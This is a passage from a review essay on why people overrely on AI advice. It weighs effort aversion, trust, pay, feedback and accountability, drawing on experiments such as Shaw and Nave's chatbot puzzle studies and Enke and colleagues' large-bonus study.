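An explanation that weighs effort against gain can fit almost any behaviour if researchers infer the effort from the behaviour itself. Whether a user checks an answer or accepts a wrong one, they can assume that checking took whatever amount of effort would explain the choice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people given an AI-written explanation relied more on AI answers that were lists or summaries. It suggests that they were avoiding effort, since such answers are hard to verify. But *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses effort to explain the opposite behaviour. It describes radiologists who overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own, and suggests that using the AI's probabilities properly took too much thought.

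To avoid this circularity, researchers need to measure the effort of thinking first and then predict what people will do. The fifth maze study partly did this by measuring what people would pay for an explanation. They paid more for the highlighted route than for the written one, and the highlighted route also led to less overreliance. But they paid more for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, even though it had not reduced overreliance in either. The studies used different people, so nobody knows whether those who pay most to avoid effort are also the first to stop checking.

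Some people reject good advice for reasons that have little to do with effort. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. When they replaced its answer with their own, they were right only about 25% of the time. One treatment lowered the rate at which they followed the AI by 4.5 percentage points, and their performance dropped. Rejecting the advice didn't save them work, and extra effort did little to improve their chances of being right in this task.

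Most users don't know how often their AI is wrong, so they can only weigh the effort of checking against a guess at its gain. If the user in the worked example believes the AI is right 98% of the time when it is actually right 70% of the time, they will expect checking to gain 0.12 when it would gain 1.8. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI's accuracy leads workers to hand more tasks to it and do worse by their employer's standards, while underestimating it leads them to do more of the work themselves.

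Experience can correct these beliefs, but only slowly. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving ten right answers in a row, so a user could easily think it never makes mistakes. A user who never checks its answers may not notice when one is wrong. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly replaced with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% for answers from people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. Among those who had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than without AI.

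If Premise 3 is only that people weigh the cost of thinking against the gain they expect, it can allow for mistaken beliefs. *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* describes a model of this kind, in which people learn from experience which features of a situation make cognitive control worthwhile. A student might learn that the AI often gets statistics questions wrong, and check only those answers. But this version is harder to test, because researchers have to measure people's beliefs as well as the cost of effort to them.

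Researchers can also mistake a simpler process for the weighing of costs and gains. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Vassena and colleagues. In the experiment, 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between pairs of images worth different amounts of money. Vassena and colleagues had concluded that people deliberately settle for less evidence when a choice is hard, to answer in time.

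When Ritz and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people need less evidence as the deadline approaches, however hard the choice, the original effect disappeared and, if anything, reversed. They also simulated choices with no deliberate adjustment, and the original type of analysis still detected an adjustment. The reanalysis doesn't refute expected value of control theory. Vassena and colleagues had tested their own variant of it, and Shenhav is an author of both the original theory and the reanalysis.

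A similarly simple rule could explain why people accepted more wrong answers in larger mazes and fewer when a route was highlighted, but not why participants in the fourth study responded to a larger bonus. People might spend 20 seconds on every maze and accept the AI's exit if they haven't finished by then. They would finish fewer of the larger mazes and more of those with a highlighted route, so they would seem to weigh effort against accuracy while following a fixed rule. A larger bonus would not change their behavior, so at least some participants in the fourth study seem to have adjusted their effort to what a correct answer was worth.

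### When skipping the check is sensible

Whether checking is worth the effort depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. Like the worked example, the table assumes that checking catches 60% of errors and sets the effort of checking at 1.

| AI's accuracy | Gain from checking if a correct answer is worth 10 | Value of a correct answer above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.80 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 8.3 |
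| 90% | 0.60 | 16.7 |
| 95% | 0.30 | 33.3 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 166.7 |

The simulated AI in the maze studies was right 80% of the time because Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted it to be about as accurate as the participants. This suited a study of overreliance, since people had no other reason to favour the AI's judgment or their own. But in the table, checking is worth the effort when the AI is right 80% of the time, and not when it is right 90% of the time. A user who skips the check with a more accurate AI may be acting sensibly, even if doing so in the maze studies would have been a mistake.

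The accuracy of current AI models depends heavily on the question. The best models rarely fail on routine homework problems but are less dependable on obscure facts or questions that require information the user hasn't given them. A student using one for ordinary algebra is therefore closer to the bottom row of the table than to the maze studies, but may be closer to the top row when asking about a little-known historical event. An experiment with a fixed error rate of 20% could overstate the value of checking the algebra and understate the value of checking the history.

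The table's figures also depend on users catching the same share of errors however accurate the AI is. As models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If users caught only 20% of the errors made by an AI that is right 99% of the time, a correct answer would need a value of 500 before checking was worth the effort.

Checking can also lead people to reject right answers. In the worked example, checking corrects six answers in every hundred. If it also led the user to reject six of the AI's 90 right answers, the effort would bring no net gain. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this trade-off and finds that a tendency to accept the AI's advice is an advantage when the AI is more accurate than the person, and a disadvantage when the person is more accurate. An expert and a beginner may therefore be right to treat the same AI differently.

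A sensible choice for the user may still be bad for other people. A worker who accepts an AI's summary without checking it saves time, but an error in it may harm a client. Because the worker weighs the effort of checking only against their own stakes, they will check less than the client would like. An employer could raise those stakes by holding the worker responsible for errors, or could make checking easier. If the effort of checking were 0.5 instead of 1, checking would be worthwhile in the worked example even though the AI is right 90% of the time.

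For a student, a correct answer may be worth less than what they learn by working it out. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that people learn to judge for themselves partly by checking an assistant's answers, and that they can reasonably stop checking if the assistant is always right. They might then learn less from it than from an assistant known to make mistakes, even if the accurate one explains every answer correctly. So far, only a simulation supports this prediction, which the theory calls the accuracy paradox. If it is correct, a student who never checks a highly accurate AI will do well on their homework but may be less able to judge answers without the AI.

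## The cognitive miser: fixed habit or response to circumstances

People in the maze studies accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more, so at least some of them adjusted their effort to the stakes. By contrast, the older view that people are cognitive misers, read strictly, means that they take mental shortcuts out of habit, whatever the circumstances. If that were true, Premise 3 would be false, and a student would skip an AI tutor's questions before an important exam as readily as on a pointless worksheet.

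### From bounded rationality to the cognitive miser

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have too little time, information and mental capacity to compare every option and pick the best, as economic theory assumed they did. Simon called this limit bounded rationality. It doesn't imply that people are reluctant to think, because someone could think as hard as possible and still have to settle for a good enough option rather than the best one.

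The psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor introduced the term "cognitive miser" in 1984. They also assumed that mental capacity is limited, but concluded that people "take shortcuts whenever they can". A miser saves money even with plenty in the bank, so the metaphor suggests that people avoid thinking even when they could easily do more of it. For example, psychologists used the idea to explain stereotyping, since judging a stranger by their group takes less thought than getting to know them.

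Dual-process theories describe how such shortcuts might work by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), labels that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In many versions, people answer intuitively and deliberate only if something seems wrong. The Cognitive Reflection Test checks whether people deliberate by giving them puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. On the cognitive miser view, people who say 10 cents could have checked the sum but didn't bother.

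The psychologist Wim De Neys disputes the common assumption that only deliberation can produce the answers usually credited to it. Some people may think of 5 cents straight away. If so, a right answer doesn't prove that someone thought hard, and researchers who use these puzzles can mistake skill for effort.

### People who choose how hard to think

Later psychologists described people as "motivated tacticians", who switch between quick and thorough thinking depending on their goals. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed a similar idea in detail in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). They broke decision strategies down into small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two, and measured effort by counting the steps.

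Suppose someone is choosing among four apartments, each rated on five features. A thorough strategy is to multiply each rating by the feature's importance, add up the results and take the apartment with the highest total. This requires 20 multiplications, 16 additions and three comparisons. A quick strategy is to take the apartment that is best on the most important feature, which requires only three comparisons. Both strategies will usually pick the same apartment if that feature matters far more than the others, but the quick one may miss a much better apartment if all five matter about equally. Payne and colleagues found that people tend to change strategy in response to such differences in importance. Under severe time pressure, a quick strategy can produce better choices than a thorough one the person has no time to finish.

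If cognitive misers deliberate whenever circumstances prompt them to, they are hard to tell apart from adaptive decision makers. The predictions differ clearly only if taking shortcuts is a fixed habit. In that case, people should accept an AI's wrong answers about as often whether or not mistakes matter, even after learning that the AI makes mistakes. Adaptive users should reject more wrong answers when mistakes matter or when they learn that the AI makes them, while still accepting right answers. They should also be more willing to use a tutor that makes them think if they have to sit an exam without AI.

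### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on how people use AI to solve puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The 1,372 participants included a small online sample used to replicate the first experiment. Shaw and Nave call AI reasoning "System 3" because it happens outside the brain, and they call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person hands over part of a task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

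In Study 1, 359 people each tried to solve seven puzzles in a laboratory. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. Those with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

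The table shows how often people in all three experiments followed the chatbot after opening the chat. The last column shows how many puzzles people solved without it. In Study 1, this figure comes from a separate group. In the other two studies, everyone did one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
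| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often think of the same wrong answers by themselves. Those without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, about 14 percentage points less than people without AI, and 71.0% of those on which it was set to be right. They were also more confident in their answers than people without AI (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly if they happened to get more puzzles with wrong advice.

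### Time pressure

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people under it opened the chat slightly less often than those without it (on 49.9% of puzzles instead of 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to make people rely on the chatbot more.

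These steady rates don't clearly favour either view. They could reflect a fixed habit, but asking a chatbot and reading its reply also take time, so an adaptive person with 30 seconds might just as well guess. Across all three experiments combined, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people would accept wrong advice instead of correcting it, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

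Relying on the chatbot may have been a good strategy under time pressure. Among people with a time limit, those who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong, an average of about 42%. Those who opened it once or never solved 34.0%. Among people with no time limit, those who opened the chat at least twice averaged about 50%, and the rest averaged 51.5%. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

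### Pay and feedback

The clearest evidence against a fixed habit comes from Study 3, which recruited 450 people online. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 got no feedback and no pay for accuracy. Pay and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%.

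Pay and feedback seem to have made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of it, since they followed its right answers slightly more often. If people accepted AI answers out of fixed habit, both groups should have rejected about the same share.

People with pay and feedback still accepted 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, probably in part because some of them couldn't solve the puzzles. On the puzzle without a chatbot, 36% of them gave a wrong answer, compared with 58% of the others. Each group accepted wrong advice at a rate about 22 percentage points higher than its error rate on that puzzle. Pay and feedback may have helped people solve more puzzles without making the chatbot's wrong answers any less persuasive to those who were unsure. The comparison is rough, because people chose when to open the chat and may have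 opened it mostly for puzzles they found difficult. People also had little reason to work harder, because the payment was small, and little chance to learn how often the chatbot was wrong, because the series of puzzles was short.

We can't tell whether the pay or the feedback made the difference, because every participant in Study 3 got both or neither. Pay gives people a reason to think, while feedback shows them when an answer they believed was wrong, which may make them doubt both the chatbot and their own first guess. Feedback might also motivate people who dislike being told they are wrong. To separate these effects, Shaw and Nave would have needed two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback.

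Other researchers have since tested pay and feedback separately, with different tasks. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied pay but gave no feedback. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their AI model nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some could earn 10 cents for a correct answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one. With pay, people who had access to the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without pay, and got 16% of the answers right instead of 11%. Pay made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI, who got 27 or 28% right. Pay therefore seems to have helped by making people rely on the AI less, though they still did worse than people without it.

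In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether participants received feedback, without paying them for accuracy. In the third experiment, students discussed reasoning questions with an AI model that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had confidently got right. With feedback after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% of students if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that was not significant.

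So feedback alone can change how much people rely on an AI, and pay alone can have a smaller effect. Neither result fits a fixed habit. But these experiments are not direct replications of Study 3, since one used questions that few people could work out by thinking harder, and the other had an AI that tried to persuade people. No independent team appears to have published one.

### Effort aversion or reasonable trust

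Shaw and Nave inferred "surrender," a term that suggests people stopped thinking, from participants' answers. They counted a response as surrender if someone opened the chat and followed its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. This count would include someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

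Trusting the chatbot was also more reasonable than the 73.2% figure suggests. In Study 1, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but the people using it had no reason to expect so many errors. If they believed it was right 90% of the time and knew that they often got such puzzles wrong, they should have followed it unless they spotted a mistake, even if thinking took no effort. Shaw and Nave's own business school acknowledges in an article about the research, Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), that deferring to an AI may be entirely rational when it is more accurate than human judgment.

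People seem to start with favourable beliefs about AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a model to people's choices, which suggested that they initially took an AI to be about 65% accurate when it reported 50% confidence. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. This looks like ordinary learning about how reliable a source is, but the learning was incomplete. In their first experiment, which used questions students were unsure about, the AI still persuaded 61% of those who had already seen it be wrong four times.

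Marcoccia and colleagues say that a central obstacle to research on AI reliance is that following AI advice can be rational. They argue that their film questions avoid this problem because deferring to an AI that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation. But their participants didn't know the AI was nearly always wrong. Whether it was reasonable to trust the AI depends on what participants had reason to believe, so the film questions don't rule out reasonable trust.

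Shaw and Nave also measured people's trust in AI and their need for cognition. In Study 1, each standard deviation of additional trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5, while need for cognition made no significant difference (p = 0.41). In Study 2, trust again predicted following the chatbot, but need for cognition did not (p = 0.16). Need for cognition had a significant effect only when Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments. In that analysis, people with a high need for cognition were more likely to correct wrong advice instead of accepting it, though trust still had the larger effect.

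This counts somewhat against effort aversion as the main reason people accept wrong answers. But participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. Need for cognition is also a poor proxy for effort aversion, since it barely predicts who avoids effort in the demand selection task. Higher need for cognition did predict opening the chat less often in Study 1. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking are less likely to ask an AI, but believe its answer about as readily once they have asked. Bypassing a tutor to get a chatbot's answer is more like opening the chat than believing its answer, so effort aversion might explain bypass better than it explains overreliance.

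Trust and effort aversion can also work together, since people who think an AI is usually right expect to gain little by checking it. To separate them, researchers could look for changes in behaviour that changes in trust can't explain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students' reliance on generative AI for math problems varied with supervision, and interprets this as cognitive surrender. Supervision doesn't change a chatbot's accuracy, so trust in its accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. Effort aversion could explain it if students take the easier route when unsupervised, but they may also be following the teacher's rules when supervised. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell all participants exactly how accurate the AI is, then vary only how much effort it takes to check an answer. If people accepted more wrong answers when checking took more effort,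 even with plenty of time and an equal chance of spotting mistakes, trust alone could not explain the difference.

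## Whether pay and accountability make people think harder

If people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit, offering them more for good answers should make them think more. Larger bonuses reduced overreliance in the maze studies, as did pay combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's studies. But more effort and better answers don't always go together. If an employer pays for accurate reports, staff may spend longer on each one without improving it. Or the reports may improve because staff have switched to a more accurate AI and now think less. Whether pay would lead anyone to choose a judgment-preserving tool is a separate question.

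### When pay improves performance

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. The review wasn't systematic, so we can't use it to work out exactly how often pay improves performance, but it does suggest when pay is likely to help.

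Economists tended to treat thinking like physical labour, which people dislike but will do more of for money. Camerer and Hogarth add that extra effort only helps people whose skills suit the task. They describe an experiment by Libby and Lipe in which people studied 28 controls that accountants look for when auditing a firm. Some earned a flat fee, and others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five. Those paid per control worked about three minutes longer and recalled more controls from memory (12.0 against 9.8), but they were hardly better at picking them out of a list (16.3 against 15.8). This is because searching your memory for longer can turn up more items, while looking at a list for longer doesn't make an item much more familiar.

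In another study, by Awasthi and Pratt, people who earned about $2.40 for each correct judgment took 5.7 minutes instead of 4.2, but the share making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among those who scored high on a test of perceptual skill, the share fell from 44% to 21%. The money seems to have helped mainly people who could make good use of the extra time.

Pay can also make performance worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to use students' grades to predict who had won honours. They supplied a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and warned that it would be hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used it and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Nobody measured effort, but Camerer and Hogarth suggest that the paid participants were trying harder by using their own judgment. Someone with a bonus for accuracy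 might overrule a good AI for the same reason.

In these studies, introducing a small payment improved performance more often than raising an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth also point out that people who like mental effort are more likely to volunteer for experiments. Pay may therefore have more effect on people who don't volunteer.

### A month's income for a right answer

The payments may have been too small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for no extra pay, then two questions of a different type for a possible bonus. The experimenters randomly set the bonus for each session at about $1.30 or about $130. They then picked one of each student's last two questions at random and paid the bonus if the student had answered it correctly. The larger bonus was more than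 the median student's monthly income.

The questions included puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and problems about medical tests and car accidents, in which people tend to ignore how rare something is. In others, students had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The table compares students by which of the two bonuses they were offered.

| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 | Seconds per question, $130 | Correct, $1.30 | Change in correct answers with $130 |
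|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Rare events, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Rare events, in whole numbers with a diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Card rule about numbers and colours | 175 | 227 | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Card rule about drinking age | 106 | 135 | 59% | +2.8 points |

Across all tasks, students spent 39% longer on a question when the bonus was $130, but their accuracy improved significantly only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number based on their phone number and year of birth. That number influenced their estimates just as much when the bonus was large. Students took no longer with a $1.30 bonus than with no bonus, but this comparison is less reliable because the unpaid questions always came first.

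The study was large enough to rule out gains of more than about four points on the two most abstract tasks. Its estimates were less precise for the versions with whole numbers and drinking ages, where the true gain could be as large as on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to improve on average by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

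One of the medical problems shows why the extra time may have helped so little. About 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. When asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, many people give an answer that is far too high. Out of 1,000 women, about eight will have cancer and test positive, but about 95 will test positive without having it, so the chance is 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. Someone who doesn't think to count the false positives can reread the question for five minutes and still answer 80%.

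The two card tasks show the same thing, since they require the same logic. To check that nobody under 18 is drinking alcohol, you need to look at the age of the person with a beer and the drink of the 16-year-old. Most students saw this, but far fewer could apply the same reasoning to a rule about even numbers and green cards, however much they could earn. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often lack the right way of looking at such problems, and that trying harder doesn't easily give them one. The Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles are different because a tempting answer is easy to disprove once you check it.

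The large bonus also led to surprisingly little extra thinking. For a chance at a month's income, students spent an average of 72 more seconds per question, though they had plenty of time left. Enke and colleagues estimate that an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. If the minute caused that gain, it was worth about 65 cents on average with the large bonus, since only one of the two questions counted. That comes to $39 an hour, for students with a median income of about $120 a month. So either they found thinking extremely unpleasant, or they didn't believe that more of it would help.

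Students may have stopped thinking because they were sure of their answers. This is a simpler explanation than effort aversion, and it would apply even if thinking were effortless. Students rated their confidence in their answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test at 6.2 out of 7 on average, though most of those answers were wrong. Enke and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Response time is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a nervous student may spend the extra minute worrying about the money.

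Higher stakes should therefore help users of AI tools most with errors they could easily recognise if they looked, such as a chatbot's mistake in adding up a bill.

### When accountability leads to careful thought

Being accountable means expecting to justify one's views or decisions to someone else. Accountability is an attractive way to get users to think because a school or company can ask people to explain themselves without paying them, but it works only under certain conditions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when it reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that, to think carefully, people need to know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone they respect, whose views they don't know. They also need to feel no pressure to defend what they have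 already said or done. Most forms of accountability don't meet these conditions, and Tetlock says most don't improve judgment.

The reasons for these conditions are fairly intuitive. If you know what your manager thinks, you can agree with it, and if you have already taken a position, you can look for arguments in its favour. But if you have taken no position and can't guess what your manager wants to hear, the best preparation is to think of the objections yourself.

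Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied whether accountability makes people think harder, using 325 participants. Participants gave their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Participants also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, either before or after giving their opinions.

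The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant seeing an issue from only one side, and a score of 3 meant recognising different sides without connecting them.

| Expected to justify opinions to | Thoughts written before giving opinions | Thoughts written after giving opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
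| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

As predicted, people's thinking was most complex when they hadn't yet given an opinion and didn't know the other person's views. Once they had given an opinion, accountability made their thinking simpler. But even the highest average was only about 2, so most people were some way from a balanced view. The issues also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether more complex thinking led to better judgments.

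People who knew the views of the person they expected to talk to moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who expected to talk to a liberal averaged about 5.5, those who expected a conservative 4.4, and those who expected nobody 4.8. People conformed only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had thought of conformity as a cognitive miser's shortcut, which people would take whether or not they had time to think. But those who conformed may have been trying to see the issue as the other person would, which takes some effort. So conformity isn't always a sign that someone has avoided thinking.

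Accountable participants felt more nervous and uncomfortable than the others, but they also said they had more fun and liked the experiment more. This was true whether or not they had thought in a more complex way, so they may have enjoyed the prospect of a conversation more than the thinking. Still, making people answer to someone else won't necessarily make a tool less popular.

Students using answer-first tools take a position by typing an answer before they see the AI's. If a teacher will see both answers, students may look for reasons to keep their own, even when the AI has pointed out a real mistake. It might be better to tell students that the teacher will look at how they compared the two answers, and that changing their minds is fine.

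### Judging the process or the outcome

A teacher could judge how a student used an AI tool (the process) or only whether the final answer was right (the outcome). In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report that judging the process mostly worked better in laboratory experiments. People who had to explain how they made their decisions searched for information more thoroughly, judged more accurately how likely they were to be right, and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing plan. One proposed reason is that being judged on outcomes is stressful and gives people no guidance on how to improve.

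In one study, however, judging people on outcomes hurt their performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required them to take in a whole pattern at once. Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. In most experiments, people judged on their process didn't know which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to find one they could defend to anyone. Employees usually know, and can follow the approved procedure even if it is bad. The benefit in the laboratory may therefore have come from uncertainty about the evaluator's standards rather than from judging the process.

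The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. People judged on their process usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that someone valued their views. Those judged on outcomes sometimes only got a bonus for being right. Patil and colleagues note that even small changes in wording, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain", can change what people think being held accountable implies about them. Users might think less when an AI tool's request for reasons implies they are lazy than when it is worded to show interest in their reasoning.

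In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) discuss how process and outcome accountability can each go wrong among intelligence analysts. Analysts judged on their process can focus on looking rigorous, which distracts them from the events they are supposed to understand. Those judged on outcomes can make their record look better by predicting easy things. Similarly, students could write a long justification for an AI answer they never checked, or choose problems that the AI is sure to get right.

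Accountability may also have no effect. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither kind of accountability significantly reduced bias in judgments of moral character. It cites a meta-analysis which found that accountability alone doesn't strongly motivate people to perform better.

### Being accountable for using automation

Psychologists were studying automation bias before chatbots existed. It is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself, and it leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't report or to follow the aid when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in 2000, and a thesis by Wilkins cites their study as evidence that accountability improves performance with automation.

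Accountability worked less well with experienced professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to automated cockpits fly airline-style scenarios, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. The researchers found differences only when they later compared pilots by whether they said they felt accountable. But conscientious pilots may both fly more carefully and be more likely to say they feel accountable, so the finding doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would change how they fly.

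*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, the 2025 experiment in which people overrode an AI they knew was usually right, shows that being observed can make decisions worse. The 220 participants each identified 50 blurred images, choosing an answer before they saw the AI's. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

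| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviews AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 79% | 72% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Felt uncomfortable about the call | 27 of 110 people | 42 of 110 people |

The people under review didn't spend significantly longer on their first answers or on deciding whether to switch, and their first answers were no more accurate. So being observed changed their choices, but there was no sign that it made them think harder. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* explains that people who keep following an AI may worry about looking lazy or contributing little. The effect appeared mainly among participants who weren't white, but this comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

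The review seems to meet some of Tetlock's conditions for careful thought, because people knew about it before they started and the instructions were neutral about whether using the AI was good or bad. But participants only had to listen during the call, so they had no reason to prepare a justification. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which could have made them want to defend it. And they may have assumed that the caller disapproved of relying on AI, and conformed to that view. Any of these could explain the result, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards, which is a weakness of the theory.

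The effect of being observed probably also depends on what the observer reviews. The caller looked at how often people used the AI, so people could look better by using it less, even when it was right. They would have had no such reason to avoid it if the caller had reviewed whether they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Encouragement from managers may also help. The same paper describes a study in which child protection workers made better decisions with an AI tool after managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings. It suggests that this may have reduced the stigma of using the tool.

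### Whether incentives change the choice of tool

None of these experiments let people choose between a tool that makes them think and one that simply answers. The honours experiment comes closest. People could follow a formula or use their own judgment, and pay made them more likely to use their judgment, which took more thought. In Holstein and colleagues' study, people also solved more images themselves when they earned a bonus for it. But that bonus rewarded the effortful option directly, while most rewards in schools and workplaces are for results.

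Rewards for results could push students towards a tutor if the marks come from an exam without AI, or towards a chatbot if they come only from homework. Accountability could also have either effect. A student who has to explain a solution to the class has a reason to understand it, but one who knows that the teacher likes the tutor may open it for show and get the answers from a chatbot.

To test this, researchers could let students choose between an answer-first tutor and an ordinary chatbot for several weeks of homework. They could pay some students for correct homework and others for their scores on a later test without AI, and vary the size of the payment in each group. Other students could expect to explain their solutions to someone whose opinion of AI they didn't know. The researchers would need to ask students beforehand which tool they expected to learn more from. They would then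 need to record which tool students chose, how long they worked and how much they learned, since a payment could change one of these without changing the others. If a large payment for test scores didn't lead more students to choose a tutor they believed would help them, that would count against premise 3.

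## Experiments with AI tools that make users think first

According to premise 4, a judgment-preserving tool takes more effort than an available alternative, with no benefit the user can see. Researchers have tested parts of this premise in experiments with cognitive forcing functions, which are design features meant to keep people from quickly accepting advice. If effort aversion explains why people dislike these designs, people should find that they take more effort than simpler ones and like them less for that reason.

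### The meal experiment

In the best-known of these experiments, Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals. People had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrate, which contained little.

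Two simple designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion and explained how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Of the three forcing designs, one showed the suggestion and explanation only on request, one showed them after the person had made a first decision, and one showed them after a 30-second wait. In a sixth condition, people had no AI.

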